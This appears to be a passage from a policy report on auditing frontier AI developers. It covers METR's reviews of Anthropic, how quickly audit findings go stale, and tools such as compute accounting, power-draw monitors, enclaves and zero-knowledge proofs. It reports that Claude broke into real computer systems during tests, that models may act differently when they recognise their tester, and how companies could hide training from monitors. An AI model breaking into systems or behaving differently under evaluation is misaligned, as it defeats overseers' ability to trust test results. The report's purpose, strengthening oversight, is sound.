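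This suggests that the right access can matter more than a few extra weeks. But only one team had to work this way, and it might have succeeded with more time or better luck. When Anthropic cited the experiment in its 2025 report, METR also objected that the planted behaviours were broad, common and surprising. METR therefore thought it unremarkable that auditors caught them, especially auditors with the training data, and doubted that the result was much evidence about subtler or rarer problems. Bricken and colleagues later used AI agents as the auditors, but with the same kind of planted flaw, so METR's objection applied to their result too.

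The players also had two advantages that an auditor of a real company lacks. They had good reason to think there was a flaw to find, and the organisers gave the three successful teams the data that had created it. A real developer might leave such data out, perhaps by accident.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

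### Has anyone reached moderate assurance?

The best candidate for AAL-2 is a METR study, which ended on 29 October 2026, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The table compares the study with the main features of an AAL-2 audit.

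| AAL-2 feature | What happened at Anthropic | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Months of work | Just over eleven weeks | Yes |
| Extensive non-public records | METR saw benchmark results, compute and staffing data, and the private risk report | Largely |
| Interviews with staff | About 15 | Largely |
| Repeating the company's tests | METR recalculated trends from Anthropic's scores | Partly |
| Checking how the company allocates computing power | Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | No |
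| Coverage of systems and company practices | METR studied one question | No |
| Independence | METR took no fee but used free tokens, and one team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic | Partly |

The access clearly helped, because only someone with both versions of Anthropic's report could have seen how much the public wording left out. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

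Using the same access, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. It still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

The narrow scope needn't rule out AAL-2, since Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to focus on particular areas. The cancelled check is a bigger problem. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew the check before METR reached a conclusion. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to look at such records. If a company can withdraw a question during an audit, the findings cover only what the company was willing to have examined. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building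 AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Readers also have to take much of the result on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports if boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full text. Redaction alone therefore wouldn't disqualify the study, but it makes METR's independence more important, and METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

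The amount of work was also small for this level. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 140 auditor-days. At the invented rate of $2,000 a day used earlier, that would cost $280,000, slightly less than the bottom of the range for AAL-1 and just over a quarter of the $1 million estimated for AAL-2.

The four-company pilot doesn't qualify either. It covered more companies and gave METR direct access to internal models, but METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. On the public evidence up to early December 2026, nobody has completed an AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer. This doesn't show that one was impossible. The compute check, at least, was missing because Anthropic withdrew it, and METR never got far enough to find out whether it could have done the work.

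Anthropic has since offered more access. On 15 October, it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Six people working full time would match the earlier study's 140 auditor-days in less than five weeks. They could also be in Anthropic's offices when it next decides whether to release a model.

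## How long does an audit's conclusion stay valid?

An auditor working inside the company may see a change as it happens, but readers usually get a published conclusion weeks or months after the period it covers. METR's four-company pilot covered the weeks up to 16 March 2026, and METR published it 64 days later. Anthropic's August risk report described the company as of 15 July, and the blogger thezvi (2026) commented on the month's lag in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review of that report came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report described.

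### Why conclusions expire

An audit's conclusion can lapse for several reasons, the most obvious being a new model. On 8 May 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. METR limited its conclusion to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and a footnote excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The review was therefore already out of date in one important respect when it appeared. Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview, but if a company starts using a new internal model after the auditor leaves, they may not notice that the conclusion has lapsed.

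An audit's conclusion can also lapse when the model stays the same but the system around it changes, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". For example, a company might change the filters, the tools, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or the routing, which determines which model answers which request.

Claude Fable 5 changed in this way within a month of its release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic took it offline on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with a new filter, which blocks a technique that Amazon had used to get around the safeguards. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead (Anthropic, 2026). *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that the weights didn't change. An auditor's finding in June that the technique worked would no longer have described the product by 2 July. A June score for Fable 5's cybersecurity skills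 would also be out of date, because a different model now answers some of the requests.

A change can also make a reassuring finding too optimistic. Fable 5 launched with a policy that covertly limited its use for AI research, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). An auditor who tested the limited version without knowing about the limits could have underestimated how much the model would help researchers after the reversal.

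Facchini tested how well the results of a bias audit hold up after a year. In September 2025, four models, each from a different company, decided how much to invest in a start-up, with only the founder's name and university varying. A year later, the developers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but it showed different biases when given exactly the same prompts. Its preference for graduates of elite universities was about a fifth weaker, and its preference for French names had vanished.

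A shift this large in the overall pattern would arise by chance about one time in 200, although no single bias passed the strictest test on its own. Facchini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or had swapped in another model. In a repeat test after five weeks, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates was clearly stronger. It would therefore be hard to choose one validity period that suits every model. Some findings lasted much better than others, though. Every model favoured elite graduates in every run, including the newer models that had replaced the old ones, even though the size of that preference changed.

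A conclusion can turn out to be wrong even if nothing has changed since the audit. According to ai.rud.is, the eleven-month gap in the filter also led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. Part of the basis for that rating was wrong from the start, and monitoring for changes doesn't catch errors of this kind.

### Matching the checks to the rate of change

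Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Continuous monitoring would cover the live product's behaviour and settings.

This seems much better than a single yearly audit, such as the bias audits of hiring software that New York City accepts for up to a year. But parts of a company that usually change slowly can sometimes change quickly. An executive can waive a release rule in an afternoon, and a reviewer who comes once a year may not hear about it. The event-triggered reviews also depend on someone telling the auditor about the event.

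To stop people relying on old conclusions, Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the filter settings and the way customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would drop a level or carry a warning until the auditor had reviewed the change. A simpler certificate would only have an expiry date. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate.

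Nobody has settled what counts as a material change. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large a misstatement must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues say AI has no such consensus. If every new line in a system prompt counted, a frontier developer's certificate would almost never be in force, but counting only new models would leave out changes like Fable 5's July filter. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), one practitioner called a system's robustness valid only for a specific context and time, while another warned against reassessing it after every minor change.

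A promising compromise is to let findings lapse one at a time. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of evidence have an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration tested, and a list of what it depends on. For example, an audit might find that a model can't design a working cyberattack, that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and that staff followed the release rules in March. A new filter would void only the finding about the filter. New training would void the finding about cyberattacks and perhaps the one about the filter. The finding about March would stay true, but over time it would become weaker evidence of the company's current practice.

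Srivastava has tried the scheme only on an invented customer-refund system and says nobody has validated it. The scheme also relies on auditors listing the dependencies correctly. If they don't realise that a model could learn to design attacks by searching the web, they won't retest the model when the company adds a search tool.

Auditors would also need to hear about changes in time, and ordinary customers often don't. Facchini read the policies and contracts of six companies that develop or host models, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The companies' policies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral had both promised six months, but each gave three for the models in the study. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It recorded the switch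 in a changelog, but the old name still worked. An auditor could negotiate better terms.

### Detecting changes from outside

If a company doesn't announce a change to its model, auditors may still be able to detect it with a fingerprint, a record of how the model answered certain prompts at the time of the audit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With randomness turned down as far as possible, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later repeats each prompt three times and compares the answers.

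Chauvin and colleagues tested this on nine small open models they had deliberately altered. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method would rank the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. The rate of false alarms depends on how big a difference the auditor chooses to treat as a change. The best rival method that also used only outputs, adapted from 2025 work, scored 61% at the same cost, compared with 50% for guessing. Running their method hourly would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Low cost matters for continuous monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an earlier project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

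They then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed that one of the eight providers had redirected requests to a different model. That is a high rate of change, but the researchers had left out the more expensive services, so the result may not hold for the most capable models. In a related survey of 131 services, they found no suitable prompts for about a fifth.

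A company might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each answer by how unlikely that model would be to write it. Honest companies use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for any overall shift and then counts the answers whose scores are still unusual.

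On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. In simulations of a company secretly sending 10% of requests to another model, the test used 200 requests and caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, it caught essentially none, even with 400 requests. In that set-up, the company substituted the previous version of the same model, a swap auditors would particularly want to notice.

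A false-alarm rate that is fine for one test can be too high for continuous monitoring. With a 6.9% rate, an auditor who ran the test every day would get about 25 false alarms a year from a single honest service. The test also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor would need white-box access to use it on a closed model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that fingerprints based only on outputs are less reliable than those that use a model's internals.

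Neither method would reliably catch configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues note that little research exists on detecting changes to system prompts or filters. For example, Fable 5's July filter acts on certain cybersecurity requests, so a fingerprint made of short, random prompts would probably never trigger it.

### Signed logs and one-way links

With the company's cooperation, auditors can check the configuration directly. During the audit, software computes a short code from the weights, system prompt and filter settings. Changing a single character in any of these files produces a different code. The machines that serve customers then regularly recompute the code and record it in a digitally signed log, which nobody can edit later without leaving a trace. If the code changes, the auditor knows that the configuration has changed but still has to find out whether the change matters.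 The log covers only the machines and files that the company has connected to it, so it can't by itself prove that the company hid nothing.

The company may worry that a monitoring connection would let hackers in. Brundage and colleagues suggest a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. It could send out a small, pre-agreed signal, for example that a data centre is still running the audited model and not training a new one, but nobody could use it to send commands back in. As a low-tech alternative, they suggest placing auditors inside the company permanently, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants.

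### How much of a model's life an audit can cover

Suppose a company replaces its model every *L* months, and an audit that begins on the day of release takes *D* months. If the conclusion holds until the next model arrives, the share of the model's life that a finished audit covers is:

coverage = (*L* − *D*) / *L*, or zero if *D* is greater than *L*

If *L* is five months, a one-month audit covers the last 80% of the model's life and a four-month audit covers the last 20%. A six-month audit finishes too late to cover any of it.

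The table applies the formula to real models. The 29 and 69 days are roughly how long METR took to review Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, and 90 days is a plausible length for a short AAL-2 audit. Fable 5's run ends on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out with adjusted safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). The dates for the Google and OpenAI models come from Facchini.

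| System | Length of run | 29-day audit | 69-day audit | 90-day audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, from release until Google redirected requests | 56 days | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5, from release until Fable 5.1 | 84 days | 65% | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 with the July filter, until Fable 5.1 | 62 days | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, from release until its planned shutdown | 640 days | 95% | 89% | 86% |

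For the two models released in 2026, a three-month audit would have finished too late. The result also depends on what counts as a material change. If the July filter does, the 69-day audit covers none of the filtered version's run. GPT-4.1's figures look far better, but they assume that the model stayed the same for 640 days, and Facchini's results suggest that it didn't. They also aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4.1 stopped being OpenAI's newest model long before its shutdown date. An audit of an old model is useful to the people who still use it but doesn't cover the company's latest risks.

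Starting an audit before release helps a great deal. If a 69-day audit of Fable 5 had begun 45 days before release, 24 days of work would have remained after it, and coverage would have risen from 18% to 71%. Some outside groups already get early access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, includes a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company may still be changing the model then, so the auditor would have to confirm that the released version is the one it tested. The auditor would also lack the evidence from public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

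Auditing the organisation helps too, because its procedures can outlast its models. If a governance finding holds for 12 months from the start of a four-month audit, it is available for the last eight months, or 67% of that period. For a model that lasts five months, an audit of the same length leaves only one month, or 20%. The auditor can also start the next governance review four months before the first finding expires, which leaves no gap. That is harder with models, because the next one may not exist yet. But a governance finding can show only whether the company has a sound way of finding out if a new model is dangerous and follows it, not whether a particular new model is dangerous.

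## What must be built before high-assurance audits are possible?

Besides the need for continuous monitoring, Brundage and colleagues name two main obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4. One is completeness, because auditors would have to rule out any undisclosed model, training run or decision that could change their conclusion. The other is secrecy, because the evidence they need is often what a company or a government most needs to protect.

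To rule out a hidden training run, the auditor has to know what all the company's computers were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this job into checking that the declared work is genuine, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper deals with agreements between rival states and considers only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months. A company would probably find it harder than a state to hide a data centre, because its suppliers and landlords keep their own records.

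Auditors also need people who are willing to talk, because computer records won't reveal every omission. If executives agree over the phone to skip a safety test, no chip log will show that agreement.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts with a count of the company's AI chips. The company keeps a registry of what each chip did. The auditor checks the entries and subtracts the verified work from what the chips could have done over the same period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the company's argument that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation.

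Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which could run for a total of 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The company accounts for those hours as follows (all figures are invented).

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 100 |
| Answering requests from customers and staff | 80 |
| Small experiments | 20 |
| Idle or under repair | 10 |
| Unexplained | 6 |
| **Total** | **216** |

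If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the six million unexplained chip-hours could include a hidden training run of up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under 10²⁵, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

This result assumes that all the declared entries are true. If a share *e* of the declared chip-hours is false, the company could have used those hours for hidden training too. With *U* unexplained chip-hours, *D* declared chip-hours and *r* operations per chip-hour, the limit becomes:

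largest hidden run = *r* × (*U* + *e* × *D*)

If 5% of the entries are false, the limit rises to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. To keep it below 10²⁵, the auditor would have to be confident that no more than about 0.4% of the declared hours are false. The accuracy of the registry therefore matters more than the unexplained remainder. Larger companies need more precise accounts, because with ten times as many chips and the same percentages, the unexplained hours alone could contain a run of 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

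Some false entries are hard to spot. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the training requires. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a company declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could claim that a third of its chips' work was repetition when the chips were training something else. In the earlier example of 100 million training hours, that would free 33 million hours, enough for a hidden run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor who can read the training code could check whether the code repeats the calculations.

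The calculation also depends on an accurate count of the chips, including any that the company rents. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in the company's own data centres and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. But even a perfect count wouldn't expose small jobs, such as stripping a model of its safeguards, which can take far less computing power than training the model did.

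### Checking what the chips did

An auditor who can't read the code might still be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from the electric current it draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything different. In this test, permitted work meant answering requests or sitting idle. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

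The software's main advantage is that it didn't need examples of forbidden work. Two earlier systems that learned from such examples identified training with 97% or 98% accuracy. But their detection rates fell as low as 43% against some disguises that weren't in those examples, though an extra test restored one system's rate.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a good result for one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need some way to combine the signals. Most frontier developers also train models openly, and the test didn't measure whether a sensor can tell declared training from undeclared training. The method therefore seems best suited to data centres that are only supposed to serve customers.

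A company could also sabotage the monitor at the start by secretly training a model while the auditor records the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all of one kind of hidden training, and nothing in the monitor's behaviour would have warned the auditor. The experiment did not test a company that adapts its disguise to the detector, which an AAL-4 auditor has to expect.

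Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical. Training a big model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a few dozen to a few hundred are enough to answer requests. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising near-term options because it needs no new chips and no access to code. It also avoids the problem of repeated calculations. But researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections, and the limits might also block permitted work such as processing video.

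Auditors could also monitor the data leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record a fingerprint of the traffic. This would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out, though it wouldn't directly prevent the training. Somebody would still have to search the site for secret transmitters and people carrying storage devices.

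### Proof of training

Proof of training is evidence that a particular model came from the declared data and procedure. In the basic method, the company saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data, settings and random numbers it used. The auditor starts from one saved copy, repeats the short stretch of training up to the next copy and checks whether the results match.

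In practice, the results may not match exactly even if the company is honest, because large-scale training isn't perfectly repeatable. According to *OVIG* (2026), techniques for making it repeatable can raise the cost or change how the training normally runs. Checking can also take longer than training, and no auditor could afford that much computation for a frontier model. In *SciCheck* (2026), verifying a small model took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining it, partly because the method includes a full training run for comparison.

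*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer resources. At every training step, the software records a compact fingerprint of the model's weights, together with short codes for the data and for the internal state of the training program. It adds these to a signed log and replays a random sample of the steps. Liu and Sharma proved that a company making a false update would have to alter many weights at once to leave the fingerprint unchanged, which would make the update easier to catch in a replay.

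They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights). For a 2-billion-parameter model, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use. By the arithmetic used earlier for sampled approvals, if 299 steps were false, replaying 1% of all steps would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, but a single false step would usually go undetected.

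An overhead of 19% is still a lot for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but it is far from prohibitive. Security is a bigger worry. The recording software runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or copy its hidden code. That may be reasonable for their purpose of letting researchers check one another's results, but a frontier developer would have more skilled engineers and much more to gain from breaking the software.

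Proof of training also covers only the runs that the company declares, so it can't establish completeness by itself. It is more useful combined with compute accounting. In the worked example, it would help the auditor confirm that the 100 million hours of declared training were genuine, which would reduce *e*.

### Testing a model in a secure enclave

An inspector wants proof that a country is keeping its promises, but the proof may reveal things that would help an enemy. Arms-control experts call this the "transparency-security trade-off". Scher and Thiergart expect that AI code and weights could become as sensitive to governments as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Auditors have secrets too, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them.

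A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from the computer's owner. The company sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result. The chip can also sign a record of the code it ran.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the pilot, which used Nvidia H100 chips and OpenMined's PySyft software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains that PySyft lets outside researchers submit their questions remotely. The partners tested GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on part of a public biology dataset. The pilot showed that the procedure could work, but it involved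 no real secrets.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test with real secrets on both sides. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. This is progress, but auditing a company requires far more than one test of a model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still wanted such methods to become much more efficient before anyone relied on them for frontier systems.

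Relying on enclaves also means trusting the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Scher and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that Nvidia hadn't designed its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that the enclaves worked only on single chips. In August 2026, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* still said that Nvidia doesn't promise to protect the H100 against sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks matter for an audit because the audited company usually has the chips in its own building.

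A company could also load a safer model into the enclave than the one it uses. The auditor could catch this by comparing short codes, as with the signed logs described earlier, but only on machines the auditor knows about. Enclaves therefore help with secrecy but don't solve the problem of completeness.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. The auditor has to trust the mathematics but not the chip that ran the calculation. First, the company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then writes the calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. To check this, the auditor issues random challenges, which a company with a false result would almost certainly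 fail.

An auditor can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is very slow. AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, whereas the proofs need exact arithmetic, often with very large numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model these take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared published proving times. Proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) took close to 15 minutes. Proving one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a company would need almost 250 years to prove a 90-day training run on the same hardware, or a thousand times the hardware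 to keep pace with training. The fine-tuning steps changed only a small add-on to the model, so proving full training would probably take even longer.

A company can avoid most of this work by proving how a model performs rather than how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses what to measure, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. After the test, the company proves the model's score. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These times are for a text of 512 tokens and cover only the main calculations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately.

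Proof generation may be speeding up quickly. The company Attestable reports that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, another leading system managed about 1.4 to 2.9 tokens a second with models more than 100 times smaller. But as of 12 August, noze found that outsiders couldn't re-run Attestable's tests and that the company hadn't said which proof system it used. Auditors can't rely on the method until outsiders can examine its security.

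Even a perfect proof of a test score could mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises who is testing it, as Transluce observed in August 2026. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they recognised the tester, but newer ones no longer do. He also said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. The tools in this section wouldn't solve it, because they only establish which model the auditor tested and what it did in the test.

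### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its own activity. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the chip could certify how much computation it performed, whether the work was training, or whether the training data contained dangerous material. Under the scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer could add up these certificates, including those for idle chips, to show that they account for a data centre's full capacity. Auditors could then do compute accounting without reading any code.

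The scheme fails if someone extracts the key, because they can then sign false statements. The auditor must also trust that nobody tampered with the chip during design or manufacture. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so the AAL-4 description includes destroying a sample of chips to look for tampering. Baker and colleagues warn that companies may have to replace existing chips that aren't secure enough.

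One way around this is to put a secure processor next to each existing AI chip. Both would sit in a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could monitor the chip's work or control which other chips it communicates with. Engineers could build the processor with older, simpler manufacturing methods, which would make the processor easier for both sides to inspect.

### How long the tools would take to build

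Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long many of these tools would take to develop. The table compares some of their estimates with the largest demonstrations described above.

| Tool | Feasibility | Development time | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip use | High | Under 1 year | – |
| Adding up verified chip use | Medium | Under 1 year | – |
| Limits on connections between chips | High | Under 1 year | – |
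| Recognising permitted work from power use | High | Under 2 years | One chip, 23.4 hours |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years | A 2-billion-parameter model |
| Confirming in an enclave that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years | – |
| Secure processors beside or inside chips | Medium | 2–5 years | – |

The short estimate for adding up chip use is a little misleading, because the total is only as reliable as the checks on the individual entries, and one of the main checks could take up to five years to develop. The estimates also assume that somebody does the work. Two years after the estimates, the demonstrations in the table are still far below the scale of a frontier developer.

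In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that engineers could design, build and install some devices outside the chip in as little as several months. They expect new features inside AI chips to take several years, because manufacturers have to redesign the chips and then sell enough of them to replace the old ones. Their estimate for external devices is shorter than Scher and Thiergart's two to five years partly because a simple device on a network cable is easier to build than a tamper-proof processor. Network equipment is a mature technology, but Harack and colleagues concede that nobody knows how hard it would be to deploy such a system at scale.

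They give a longer estimate for a whole system. They judged that nobody could verify rules about computing in data centres as of July 2025, but that a few years of intense work could make it possible. That work would include a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. Each side could test the other's models and records there without taking a copy away.

These are expert guesses, and they are not fully independent. Brundage co-wrote both 2025 reports on international agreements, and Scher co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The experts were also planning for rival states that cheat, which is closer to AAL-4 than to AAL-3. If their longer estimates are right, AAL-4 will be hard to achieve by late 2027.

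### What people can do instead

Auditors don't need to wait for most of this technology if the company gives them enough access. An inspector who can read the code running on a group of chips doesn't need sensors to infer what those chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart make this point about states, and it applies at least as well to a company that wants to cooperate.

To protect the company's secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest screening auditors carefully and dividing the sensitive material among them. One auditor might read the training code, another the chip logs and a third the records of executive decisions, so a single leak would expose only part of the material. But the auditors might all miss a contradiction between the code and the logs, so at least two of them would need to compare notes on anything suspicious.

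Auditors who work inside the company can ask an engineer about an odd entry the same day, and they may hear about a project that isn't in the registry. Critics fear such auditors will grow too friendly with the staff, a concern raised in the dispute over Anthropic's plan.

Unannounced inspections make it riskier to hide hardware, because a company can't easily move thousands of chips overnight. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records and ask operators what each group of machines is running. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI inspectors could learn from nuclear inspectors, who have long done similar work. Inspections are much less useful for catching someone who steals weights or changes a filter, which may take only minutes and leave nothing to count.

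Whistleblowers can reveal hidden decisions as well as hidden models. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden training run has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 64% if 50 people know, and 10% if only five know. If legal protection and a large reward raised each person's chance to 5%, these figures would rise to 92% and 23%.

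Rewards therefore work best against large projects that many employees have to know about. The numbers in the calculation are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, so a loyal team might keep a secret better than the calculation suggests. If AI agents do more of the work of training models, fewer people will need to know about a hidden run, and rewards will become less effective.

Together, these methods could probably support a first AAL-3 audit now, at a company willing to open its code, records and data centres. To hide a major training run, the company would have to get it past the chip count, the code review and the interviews, and keep every employee who knew about it quiet. Brundage and colleagues also think procedures available today can support AAL-3 pilots, though they doubt that all of these procedures would scale, partly because vetting people takes so much effort.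 People also can't fully replace the cryptographic evidence AAL-3 calls for. For a first pilot, though, the company's consent seems a bigger obstacle than the technology, as Anthropic's withdrawal of METR's much simpler compute check suggests.

These methods are too weak for AAL-4. Inspectors can read the code a cheating company shows them, but without secure hardware they can't be sure the chips are running it. A few loyal or frightened insiders might never talk. Harack and colleagues think methods that rely on people are too unreliable to support an international agreement on their own. A government is also unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its most sensitive code. AAL-4 auditors also have to find fairly small hidden jobs, which a handful of people could run on a small fraction of the company's chips.

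## How far could money and automation shorten an audit?

A moderate-assurance audit takes months, even at a company that willingly opens its code and records. Money can buy more auditors and more computing power, and software can take over some of the reading and testing. But auditors spend much of their time waiting for other people, and extra spending does far less to shorten those waits.

### The stages of an audit

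Brundage and colleagues want every audit to follow the same basic steps, from agreeing the scope to reporting the result. The table splits that work into eight stages.

| Stage | What software could do | What could overlap | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and access | Very little | Vetting auditors while lawyers negotiate | Agreeing on terms |
| Planning | Draft tests from the safety case | Starting during contract talks | Deciding which risks matter most |
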